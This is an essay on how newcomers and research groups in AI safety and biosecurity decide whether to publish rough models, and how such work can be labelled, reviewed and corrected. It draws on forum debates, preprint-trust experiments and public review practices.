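In *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a newcomer to AI alignment described trying to decide whether to publish an idea for making AI safer. The author didn't know whether the question of danger even applied to it. They suspected that a beginner's work would have no real impact, but worried that, if someone used it, it might reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. They noticed that they called the idea important when they worked on it and unimportant when they wanted to justify publishing it.

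The newcomer tried adapting a calculation that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made for the whole field. Christiano guessed that safety researchers made up 1% to 10% of AI researchers, and that their work sped up AI about 10% as much as working on AI progress directly would have. He also guessed that a month of faster AI progress did about ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress did good. Multiplying these guesses puts the harm at 1% to 10% of the benefit. Applying this to one publication would have meant guessing how many readers would use it for safety and how many to make AI more powerful. The newcomer decided that reliable numbers were almost impossible to find, and showed the work to someone more experienced.

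In the comments, Neel Nanda argued that newcomers wildly overthink the harms of publishing, since their ideas are usually wrong, which is a normal part of learning, and the anxiety may drive them out of the field. Another commenter, who worried that alignment research had already sped up AI a great deal, agreed that first projects were unlikely to matter much and was more concerned about experienced researchers. Someone replied that asking for approval has a social cost, and that they would publish fewer blog posts if each had to go to someone like Chris Olah first.

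The newcomer pointed out that publication can be irreversible. A commenter answered that this is true of almost any internet comment, so the decision should depend on how much harm to expect. The newcomer later added a note agreeing with Nanda and saying that they had been too new to judge the danger, and that their determination never to advance AI even slightly had held back their own progress.

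Nanda's argument makes sense for ordinary first projects, because checking all of them would take a lot of work and prevent little harm. It is weaker for a strategic model that describes a specific vulnerability, since a newcomer can discover one by accident without any technical skill. Newcomers could therefore publish by default and ask for advice only about passages that seem dangerous.

When advice is necessary, one good adviser may be enough. If an experienced colleague's errors are half as large as the newcomer's, letting the colleague decide about the harmful text leads to a mistake only 2% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote among five newcomers. This works only if the author accepts a refusal. An author who keeps asking different people until one approves recreates the unilateralist's curse. With up to five advisers who judge no better than the author, the harmful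 text again has a 58% chance of being approved.

### Whose fears should count?

Researchers often hear about a supposedly dangerous idea from someone else and think it harmless. The LessWrong post *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* advises keeping such an idea secret if it is exfohazardous according to other researchers' models, even if those models seem absurd. Exfohazardous information is safe for one person to know but dangerous if many people know it. If everyone passed on whatever they personally considered harmless, dangerous ideas would leak, or researchers would stop confiding in people who disagreed with them. The advice excludes anything a person already knew or later discovered independently. Otherwise, a stranger could forbid someone to discuss even a familiar subject, such as birds, by declaring it dangerous.

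A commenter noticed that the rule could still be too restrictive. Suppose Alice describes her research to a colleague, and Bob thinks it is dangerous. Under the rule as written, the colleague could no longer discuss Alice's work. "Why am I deferring to Bob, who is completely unrelated?" the commenter asked, adding that some people consider almost everything dangerous. Read this way, the rule gives everyone in the field a veto. If ten people can each object, they will block a text with a value of +1 in 82% of cases.

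The author hadn't meant this and restated the rule more narrowly, saying that someone who learns an idea from a person who considers it dangerous should keep it secret until they would have learned it anyway. Bob can therefore ask for secrecy about what he reveals, but he has no say over what Alice reveals about her own work.

This is close to the ordinary duty to keep a secret, as several commenters noted, but the author thought it was still worth stating because people who don't think an idea is dangerous may feel free to repeat it. The narrower rule makes it safer for researchers to confide in people with different views, but it doesn't remove the curse, since anyone who discovers the idea independently can still publish it. It can also be hard to apply, because people can't easily tell whether they would have found an idea on their own, and the author warned that a secret may steer their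 research until they seem to rediscover it. The rule would also stop people from publicly correcting a mistaken fear they heard in confidence. Bob should therefore ask whether someone is willing to keep a secret before revealing it.

A group that has agreed to decide together could use majority rule and also give each member a veto. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, argue that this is better than requiring unanimity because members with mild doubts can vote no, still let the majority decide, and save the veto for serious objections. For an informal model, this would make it easier to object to a passage without blocking it, but one overcautious person could still use the veto too often.

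### Asking for advice is itself a disclosure

An adviser usually has to read the dangerous part of a draft to judge whether it is dangerous, so each extra person consulted is another who might disclose it. In Bostrom and colleagues' opening example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of the group think publication is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference and the details soon spread.

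Suppose a researcher has an idea that would be harmful to publish, with a true value of −1, and nobody else knows it. Deciding alone, she publishes it 16% of the time. A majority vote with four colleagues would approve it only 3% of the time, but if each colleague also has a 5% chance of accidentally leaking it, the idea gets out 21% of the time. Consultation reduces the danger only if each colleague's chance of leaking it is below about 3.5%. Unless the colleagues promise to accept the result, any of the five can publish, and the chance that at least one does is 58% even without accidental leaks. She should therefore get their agreement to keep the secret and abide by the vote before she shows them the draft.

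Consulting people who already know the idea carries much less risk, and they are also the people who could publish it. However, an author may not know who they are. Sharing the idea with only a few trusted readers reduces the risk, but if those readers all know one another, they may share the same bias.

Biosecurity researchers in effective altruism have had trouble with this kind of consultation, according to the EA Forum post *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*. Even senior people disagree about what is safe to share, and they can't always explain their reasons to juniors without spreading dangerous information. Juniors therefore defer to them without learning to judge for themselves. One researcher quoted in the post said that many juniors fixate on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment. If twenty juniors follow the same two advisers, a vote among all of them adds little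 information beyond the advisers' own opinions.

The secrecy also makes it harder to persuade outsiders. Powered respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and the post's author estimates that they last only about five years. Governments would want strong evidence before spending this much, but advocates may feel unable to describe the threat in detail. A professor sympathetic to the movement couldn't understand how its biosecurity researchers expected to solve a problem without discussing it.

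The author suggested a manual on what counts as dangerous, a hotline for newcomers and a restricted online forum. A newcomer could check a draft against the manual without showing it to anyone, although a manual with detailed examples might itself be dangerous. The hotline and the forum could deal with unusual cases, but people would have to reveal something to use them.

The head of the biosecurity grant programme at Effective Giving, which advises donors, replied that dangerous information was only one reason for the field's secrecy. Effective Giving also published less because writing takes time, and because it worried about public relations and relationships with future donors. Those obstacles seemed easier to overcome, and more openness about safe subjects, such as how to maintain the norm against biological weapons, would partly make up for silence about detailed threats.

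## How should a rough model be labelled, reviewed and corrected?

Few rough models contain anything that calls for a vote or a promise of secrecy. A more common problem, which the AI 2027 team also had, is that readers may trust the numbers more than the author does. An author can warn readers at the start, post the model where people expect unfinished work, ask for reviews, and correct the text when somebody finds a mistake.

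### Saying what each claim rests on

Posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum often begin with an epistemic status, a note on how confident the author is and how much work went into the text. "A guess I wrote down in an afternoon" takes seconds to write and may stop a donor from mistaking a hunch for a year's research. But a single note covers the whole text, and the claims in a strategic model rarely deserve equal trust. In the $10 million example, the arithmetic is certain but the 10% figure for risk B is a guess. If the author only says they are "fairly uncertain", readers can't tell which part to doubt.

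Muehlhauser's *Reasoning transparency* (2017) sets out a more demanding standard for Open Philanthropy. He assumes that readers of an analysis mainly want to know how far it should change their minds. He advises writers to open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what support they have for it.

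Muehlhauser lists 17 kinds of support a writer might have for a claim, ranging from careful study of papers they feel qualified to judge, through a quick skim of papers they can barely assess, to a source they have forgotten but remember trusting. A writer can often name the kind in a few words. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser introduced a claim about a sleep-measuring device with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)". He also guessed that a better measure of sleep would cost $2 million to $20 million to develop, and warned that the estimate came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten.

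Words like "plausible" are quick to write, but readers interpret them differently, so Muehlhauser sometimes gives probabilities for claims that matter. For example, he wrote that his list of research reviews was fairly complete, then added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a precisely described type. Anyone willing to repeat the search could check whether he had. He gives these probabilities to show readers exactly what he is claiming, and doesn't ask them to assume the numbers are accurate.

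He also recommends explaining how the author reached a conclusion. In a report on which animals are conscious, he printed a table of each species' characteristics alongside his probabilities. He explained that he had started from intuition and filled in the table afterwards, because readers might otherwise have assumed that he calculated the probabilities from the table. With a similar explanation in *Timelines Forecast*, readers would have known that the RE-Bench dates came from the forecasters' own judgement, not the fitted curve.

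All this takes time, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go as far as his extreme example, GiveWell's review of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has 125 endnotes. He admits that his own earlier report on carbohydrates and obesity didn't make clear that randomised trials had influenced him most.

### A vague summary rewritten

Suppose a researcher presents the $10 million model to the foundation's board like this:

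> Our analysis suggests that risk B is highly tractable and that funders have neglected it. Considerable uncertainty remains, but a substantial share of the budget should go to B.

Nobody could ever show this to be wrong, because a "substantial share" might mean $3 million or $8 million. Following Muehlhauser's advice, the researcher might write:

> I recommend $7 million for B and $3 million for A. This depends mostly on my guess that each million spent on B removes 10% of the remaining risk. The guess comes from talking to two people who run programmes against B and may be too optimistic about them. I haven't read any studies. If my other numbers are right, B should get more than half the money as long as the true figure is between 7% and 30%, and I'm about 60% confident that it is. At 5%, A should get $8 million. The chances of catastrophe (10% for A and 2% for B) come from a survey of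 experts that I only skimmed. I spent an afternoon on this, and I already thought B needed more money when I started.

The second version is about four times as long. Most of the extra work is in varying the guess, which also showed the researcher that B should get less than half the money if the guess is above 30%, because the first few million would remove most of the risk. A board member who distrusts the two informants now knows which number to question, and a biologist with better evidence knows where to send it.

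Candour can also put an author at a disadvantage. A board may reject an applicant who admits to an afternoon's work if nine others present equally shaky guesses with confidence. The standard therefore works best when a funder requires it of every applicant, as Open Philanthropy could.

### Do outsiders understand the labels?

Muehlhauser was writing for people who read analyses closely. In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) tested whether non-scientists trust research less when they learn it is a preprint. They showed people short descriptions of five social science findings, for example that people dislike doing nothing. They randomly assigned participants to read either that the findings came from peer-reviewed journals or that they came from preprints. Participants then rated each finding's credibility from 1 to 7. The average ratings were as follows.

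| Participants | What the preprint group learned | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 204 in Germany | The findings were preprints | 4.24 | 4.09 |
| 466 in the US | The findings were preprints | 4.73 | 4.58 |
| 113 students in Germany | Preprints skip peer review, with a full explanation | 4.15 | 3.67 |
| 727 in the US, in four groups | Preprints skip peer review, with no explanation | 4.65 | 4.42 |
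| | The same, with a short explanation by the authors | 4.65 | 4.39 |
| | The same, with a short explanation from no stated source | 4.65 | 4.31 |

The word "preprint" alone made no clear difference in either country, but an explanation did. The short explanation was that independent researchers usually evaluate an article's quality and recommend for or against publishing it, and that this article had not yet been through that process. In another experiment, 52 people in Germany read a longer explanation and then rated journal articles in general at 5.63 and preprints at 4.00. This gap was much larger, probably in part because they were comparing the two directly.

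The short explanation lowered ratings by only about a quarter to a third of a point, even after Wingen and colleagues excluded American participants who twice failed simple questions about what they had read. This removed about 30% of those recruited for the last experiment. Another experiment found no effect, and they moved it to the supplement because many participants seemed not to be paying attention. Leaving out inattentive readers is a reasonable way to test whether an explanation can work, but many people who see a forecast on social media aren't paying close attention.

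All five findings had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so the explanation lowered readers' trust in work that had passed review. Wingen and colleagues accept that this can happen and prefer to err on the side of caution. A general warning on rough models lowers trust in careful and careless work alike, so readers need the specific information Muehlhauser asks for to tell the two apart.

Few authors gave even a general warning that their work had not been peer reviewed. In 2020, Wingen and colleagues examined 200 recent preprints in psychology and the social sciences. Of these, 27.5% were labelled as preprints and 15.5% mentioned the lack of peer review, but none explained that peer review is a check on quality.

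Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) asked Americans what "preprint" means and analysed 1,702 answers in *Public understanding of preprints*. About 28% of students and 10% of the general public mentioned at least one correct feature, such as the absence of peer review. One person thought it meant "Easier for the reader to understand", and another thought it meant that experts generally agreed and the text was nearly ready for printing. Some participants had just read a news story that defined the term, which helped the students but not the general public. These figures may overstate understanding, since one correct feature was enough for an answer to count as accurate, a point the ASAPbio Meta-Research Crowd raised in its public review of an early version of the study.

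The word "preprint" may itself mislead readers. *Preprints in times of COVID19* argues that it suggests a journal is about to print the article, and recommends "unrefereed manuscript" instead. The label "Epistemic status: exploratory" must be even harder for outsiders to interpret. An author who hopes to reach donors or journalists would do better to write "nobody has checked these numbers".

These experiments did not test forum posts or strategic models. Wingen and colleagues point out that the public may already trust blogs less than journals, in which case a warning would add little. The Publication Plan's *What do the public think of preprints* (2025) describes a study in which the framing of a news article affected the credibility of the research more than simply disclosing that it was a preprint. If the same is true of forecasts, a footnote about median dates could not have offset AI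 2027's title.

Authors can also address a specific misunderstanding they expect. When METR (2025) published a surprising result about how AI tools affect experienced programmers' productivity, it says it tried to minimise predictable misinterpretations without distorting the results to fit its own views, which it called a tricky balance. For the $10 million model, a predictable mistake is to conclude that B is the bigger risk because it gets more money. One sentence at the top addressing that mistake could prevent it, but a general plea for caution would not.

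### A week for unfinished posts

A venue can warn readers that a text is rough before they open it, and make authors less afraid to post rough work. In 2022 the EA Forum's staff proposed a Draft Amnesty Day. They had often heard that posting was intimidating, and that drafts sat for months until the author threw them away or someone else published the same idea.

Some readers objected that the forum needed fewer, better posts and that the proposal would bring more, worse ones. Others worried that dozens of drafts on one day would bury more useful posts and get little feedback. A defender answered that a hurried list of bullet points by the right person can be very valuable. Another said their own drafts had conclusions but lacked polish. Both sides may have been right about different authors, and the organisers could not know in advance which kind would take part.

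The forum held the event in 2022 and extended it to a week in March 2024, which produced 49 posts. A week in early 2025 produced 52, of which 14 reached at least 50 karma (a post's score from reader votes). The organiser called it a stand-out week for good content. The forum held a second week in October 2025 to see whether there was demand for another, and the next began on 23 February 2026.

These figures show that people use the event, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of rough work. The organiser didn't give the share of posts that reach 50 karma in an ordinary week, and votes measure what readers like, which may not be accurate. Authors could also enter polished work. The organiser's own contribution in 2024 had taken months, and they posted it only because of the amnesty. A deadline doesn't help everyone, either. One forum member broke a public promise of two drafts that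 year, even after inviting people to vote down the promise if they failed.

Each post carries a coloured tag on the front page, and readers who want only finished work can filter the tag out. *Draft Amnesty (2026)* provides a template that authors can add at the top, warning that they may not have polished the draft, thought it through completely or checked every fact. Authors then choose a guideline for comments. They can ask for comments that develop the ideas and explain that criticism of the argument will be less useful, welcome the usual constructive feedback, or tell readers to "Fire away!"

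Readers must still be able to understand the post. An author may write that they meant to apply the argument to moral knowledge but found the background reading too unpleasant. They shouldn't just write "Insert moral knowledge stuff", because only they would know what it means. This rule keeps readers from wasting time on text they can't follow, but it doesn't require anyone to check the facts.

The template has the same weakness as a one-line epistemic status. Its standard warning doesn't separate clumsy sentences, which are harmless, from unchecked facts, which may not be. An author can easily fix this by deleting the parts that don't apply and listing the numbers nobody has checked. The guideline that discourages criticism may help a nervous newcomer to post, but it is a poor fit for a strategic model, because a donor might act on the argument before anyone has challenged it.

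The amnesty also has limits. In 2026 a forum member asked whether posts that read like machine-written marketing would be excused. The organiser expected readers to downvote them as usual, but would be less likely to take a draft off the front page for low quality.

### Informal series from research groups

Some research groups have a regular outlet for rough results. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, publishes short updates alongside its papers. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, the team asks readers to treat the results like thoughts or preliminary experiments that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting. It says some items will lead to papers, while others are minor points it will probably never write up.

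The instruction to treat results like those shared at a lab meeting is useful because researchers know how to do that. They listen with interest, ask about obvious flaws and don't cite the result the next day. The June issue also includes unfavourable results. One item tests a way of summarising what a language model is processing over a whole message instead of word by word. An AI judge preferred the new summaries as complete descriptions 77% of the time, but when it had to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new method and 95% with the old one.

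The comparison to a lab meeting works only for the intended audience, researchers active in the field. A journalist who has never been to one may not know how much to discount what people say there. Where the updates are published is also only a weak signal that they are informal, since Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists them among its full papers, with a line describing them as small.

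METR publishes rough work on a separate *Notes* page, which is headed "Rough/unpolished research updates and speculation" and directs readers elsewhere for its main research. The entries name their authors, so readers know whose judgement they are relying on. But the same heading covers very different kinds of work. In early 2026 the page included a reference guide to AI safety laws for company staff and a post by Thomas Kwa, "A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032". These need different warnings, because readers expect a forecast to be uncertain, but a mistake in the guide could lead someone to break the law.

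Kwa's post is also a clear example of reuse. He based his model on the AI Futures Project's but cut it to eight parameters, which makes it easier for a stranger to examine. However, a heading has limits, since anyone can repeat the "99%" and "2032" in his title without mentioning the post.

METR uses the same series to correct misunderstandings of its formal work. In January 2026 Kwa responded to misreadings of METR's time horizon research and explained its limitations, and in March Alexander Barry examined how different modelling choices change the estimates. Rough notes suit clarifications because they are quick to publish. But people who saw the original graph have no particular reason to look through a page of speculative notes, so METR also needs to link to the clarifications from the research they explain.

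### Reviews that readers can see

An author who wants criticism of a posted text usually has to ask for it, because posting rarely guarantees a review. An interview study, *Preprints and Scholarly Communication*, quotes one preprint provider's estimate that only about 10% of preprints received comments.

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report in 2021 on whether advanced AI might seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. No journal had reviewed it, but Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to do so. Carlsmith (2021) published their comments that December in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, with his replies in blue. The page now links to twelve reviews. Ten are signed, including those by Kokotajlo, Soares, Lifland, Nanda and several academic philosophers. The other two are by a software engineer and a computer scientist who stayed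 anonymous.

Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe into steps, estimated the probability of each and multiplied the estimates. A spreadsheet shows each reviewer's probabilities for those steps and main objections side by side, so readers can see whether two people disagree about, for instance, when advanced AI will arrive or how likely it is to seek power. A journal's referees might have written equally good comments, but readers would normally have seen only the published article.

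Some reviewers questioned the method itself. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland argued that Carlsmith's breakdown might push everyone's estimates too low, and noted that Soares had a similar concern. Small errors compound when probabilities are multiplied. If catastrophe requires six steps and each is given an 80% chance, the total is 26%, but if the true figure for each step is 90%, the total is 53%. Catastrophe might also come by a route that skips one of the steps. Lifland would have preferred to ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

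Nobody raised an objection this basic during the private review of AI 2027's timelines model. The reason may be that Carlsmith's reviewers had to engage with his argument and give a number for each step, whereas most people who received the AI 2027 drafts read the story.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment, with funding from Open Philanthropy, collected reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They answered much the same survey as the earlier reviewers, with an added question about the "multiple stage fallacy", the mistake of making something look unlikely by splitting it into many steps. Earlier reviews had raised this worry, so the new question could test it. The superforecasters' individual numbers and comments are also public.

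The arrangement still has gaps. Open Philanthropy employed Carlsmith and chose the first reviewers, some of whom may have hoped for its grants. An academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the comments public in this format, so the published reviews may be milder or harsher than the full set. No editor could make Carlsmith change anything, so readers have to decide for themselves whether his replies answer the objections.

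A reviewer can avoid depending on the author by publishing the review independently. METR did this in October 2025 and March 2026 with its reviews of Anthropic's reports on whether the company's AI systems might sabotage its work. METR also summarised its review of the methods behind some of OpenAI's safety tests. The summary included what OpenAI did in response, which is easy to leave out but lets readers see which criticisms changed the work.

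An author can also offer a bounty for errors, as the AI Futures Project did. A bounty can reach critics the author would not have thought to invite, but it pays only those who find something. Suppose a careful check takes ten hours, one check in four finds a serious error, and the checker's time is worth $50 an hour. The prize would have to be $2,000 to make the search worthwhile, while an invited reviewer would cost $500 whatever the result. The $500 titotal received therefore looks more like thanks for work he had already chosen to do. Bounties also suit bugs better than doubtful assumptions, because the author usually decides what counts as an error and may honestly disagree that an assumption is wrong.

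### Corrections and the copies they miss

An author who corrects an error has to avoid confusing people who read the earlier text. A version history, which code repositories and preprint servers usually keep, preserves every version so that readers can compare them and nobody can quietly rewrite a failed prediction. But comparing versions is laborious, and a major change in meaning may involve very few words, as Brierley and colleagues found with preprints.

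A change log saves readers from having to compare versions themselves. Carlsmith's page of reviews opens with dated notes on what he added in October 2022, July 2023 and October 2023. A model's log should also record how each change affects the conclusion. A donor who reads "12 May: changed the guess for B from 10% to 5% after a comment, which cuts its share from $7 million to $2 million" can tell at once whether to reconsider a grant, but couldn't tell from "Updated some parameters". Lifland moved a median by 18 months in May 2025 without announcing it, so even regular readers could have missed the change.

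Forums make revision harder than it needs to be. In a LessWrong discussion about posts that are hard to follow, one participant noted that authors there seldom return to a post after publishing it. He suggested treating posts more like wiki pages, with authors rewriting them as their ideas develop and readers proposing edits. Authors would then feel less pressure to get everything right the first time. But rewriting a post can make the comments below it unintelligible, so this would work only if readers could still see the version each comment addressed.

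If the main claim fails, the author may need to withdraw the text. Leaving the page up with a notice at the top is better than deleting it, because people who follow old links will then see why it was withdrawn. The notice should identify which parts failed, since someone may have reused a part that is still sound.

A correction added to a post reaches only people who read the post afterwards. Suppose a post gets 1,000 readers in its first week and half as many in each following week, for a total of about 2,000. A correction after one week is too late for half of them, and a correction after four weeks is too late for 94%. After eleven weeks, roughly the time between AI 2027's release and titotal's critique, only about one reader would be left to see it. Some texts attract new readers for years, as AI 2027 might, which makes a late correction more useful. Even so, an author who finds a serious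 mistake should write a new post about it and contact the people known to have used the model, which may take only a few emails in a small field.

Copies are much harder to correct or label. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a preprint claimed an "uncanny similarity" between the new coronavirus and HIV. Wingen and colleagues recount that it set off a social media discussion about whether the virus was an engineered bioweapon, an idea that became one of the pandemic's leading conspiracy theories. Retracting the preprint did not remove those posts. The server, bioRxiv, apparently responded by adding a warning to its site that preprints are preliminary, but people who see only a screenshot of a preprint don't see the site's warning. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* gives an example from 2016, when some news outlets covered a preprint linking mobile phone radiation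 to cancer in rats without mentioning that it was a preprint.

Careful readers also change findings when they repeat them. In the last of Wingen and colleagues' experiments, simply telling participants that preprints skip peer review lowered their ratings of preprints, though the effect was only just statistically significant. Fleerackers and colleagues write that participants who were told this still trusted preprints as much as journal articles unless they also read a longer explanation. They concluded that the terms mean little to the public on their own, and the science blog Absolutely Maybe quoted that conclusion. The survey by Fleerackers and colleagues supports the conclusion, so the error did little harm. But it got through peer review, and Wingen and colleagues could not have fixed it by correcting their own paper.

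Authors can make a number harder to quote without its main assumption by putting both in the same sentence, as in "B should get $7 million if each million removes 10% of the risk." Cotra asked readers not to pass her graphs around, a request that depended on their cooperation. Authors can put a graph's date, its version and the word "guess" inside the image, where a screenshot will usually keep them.
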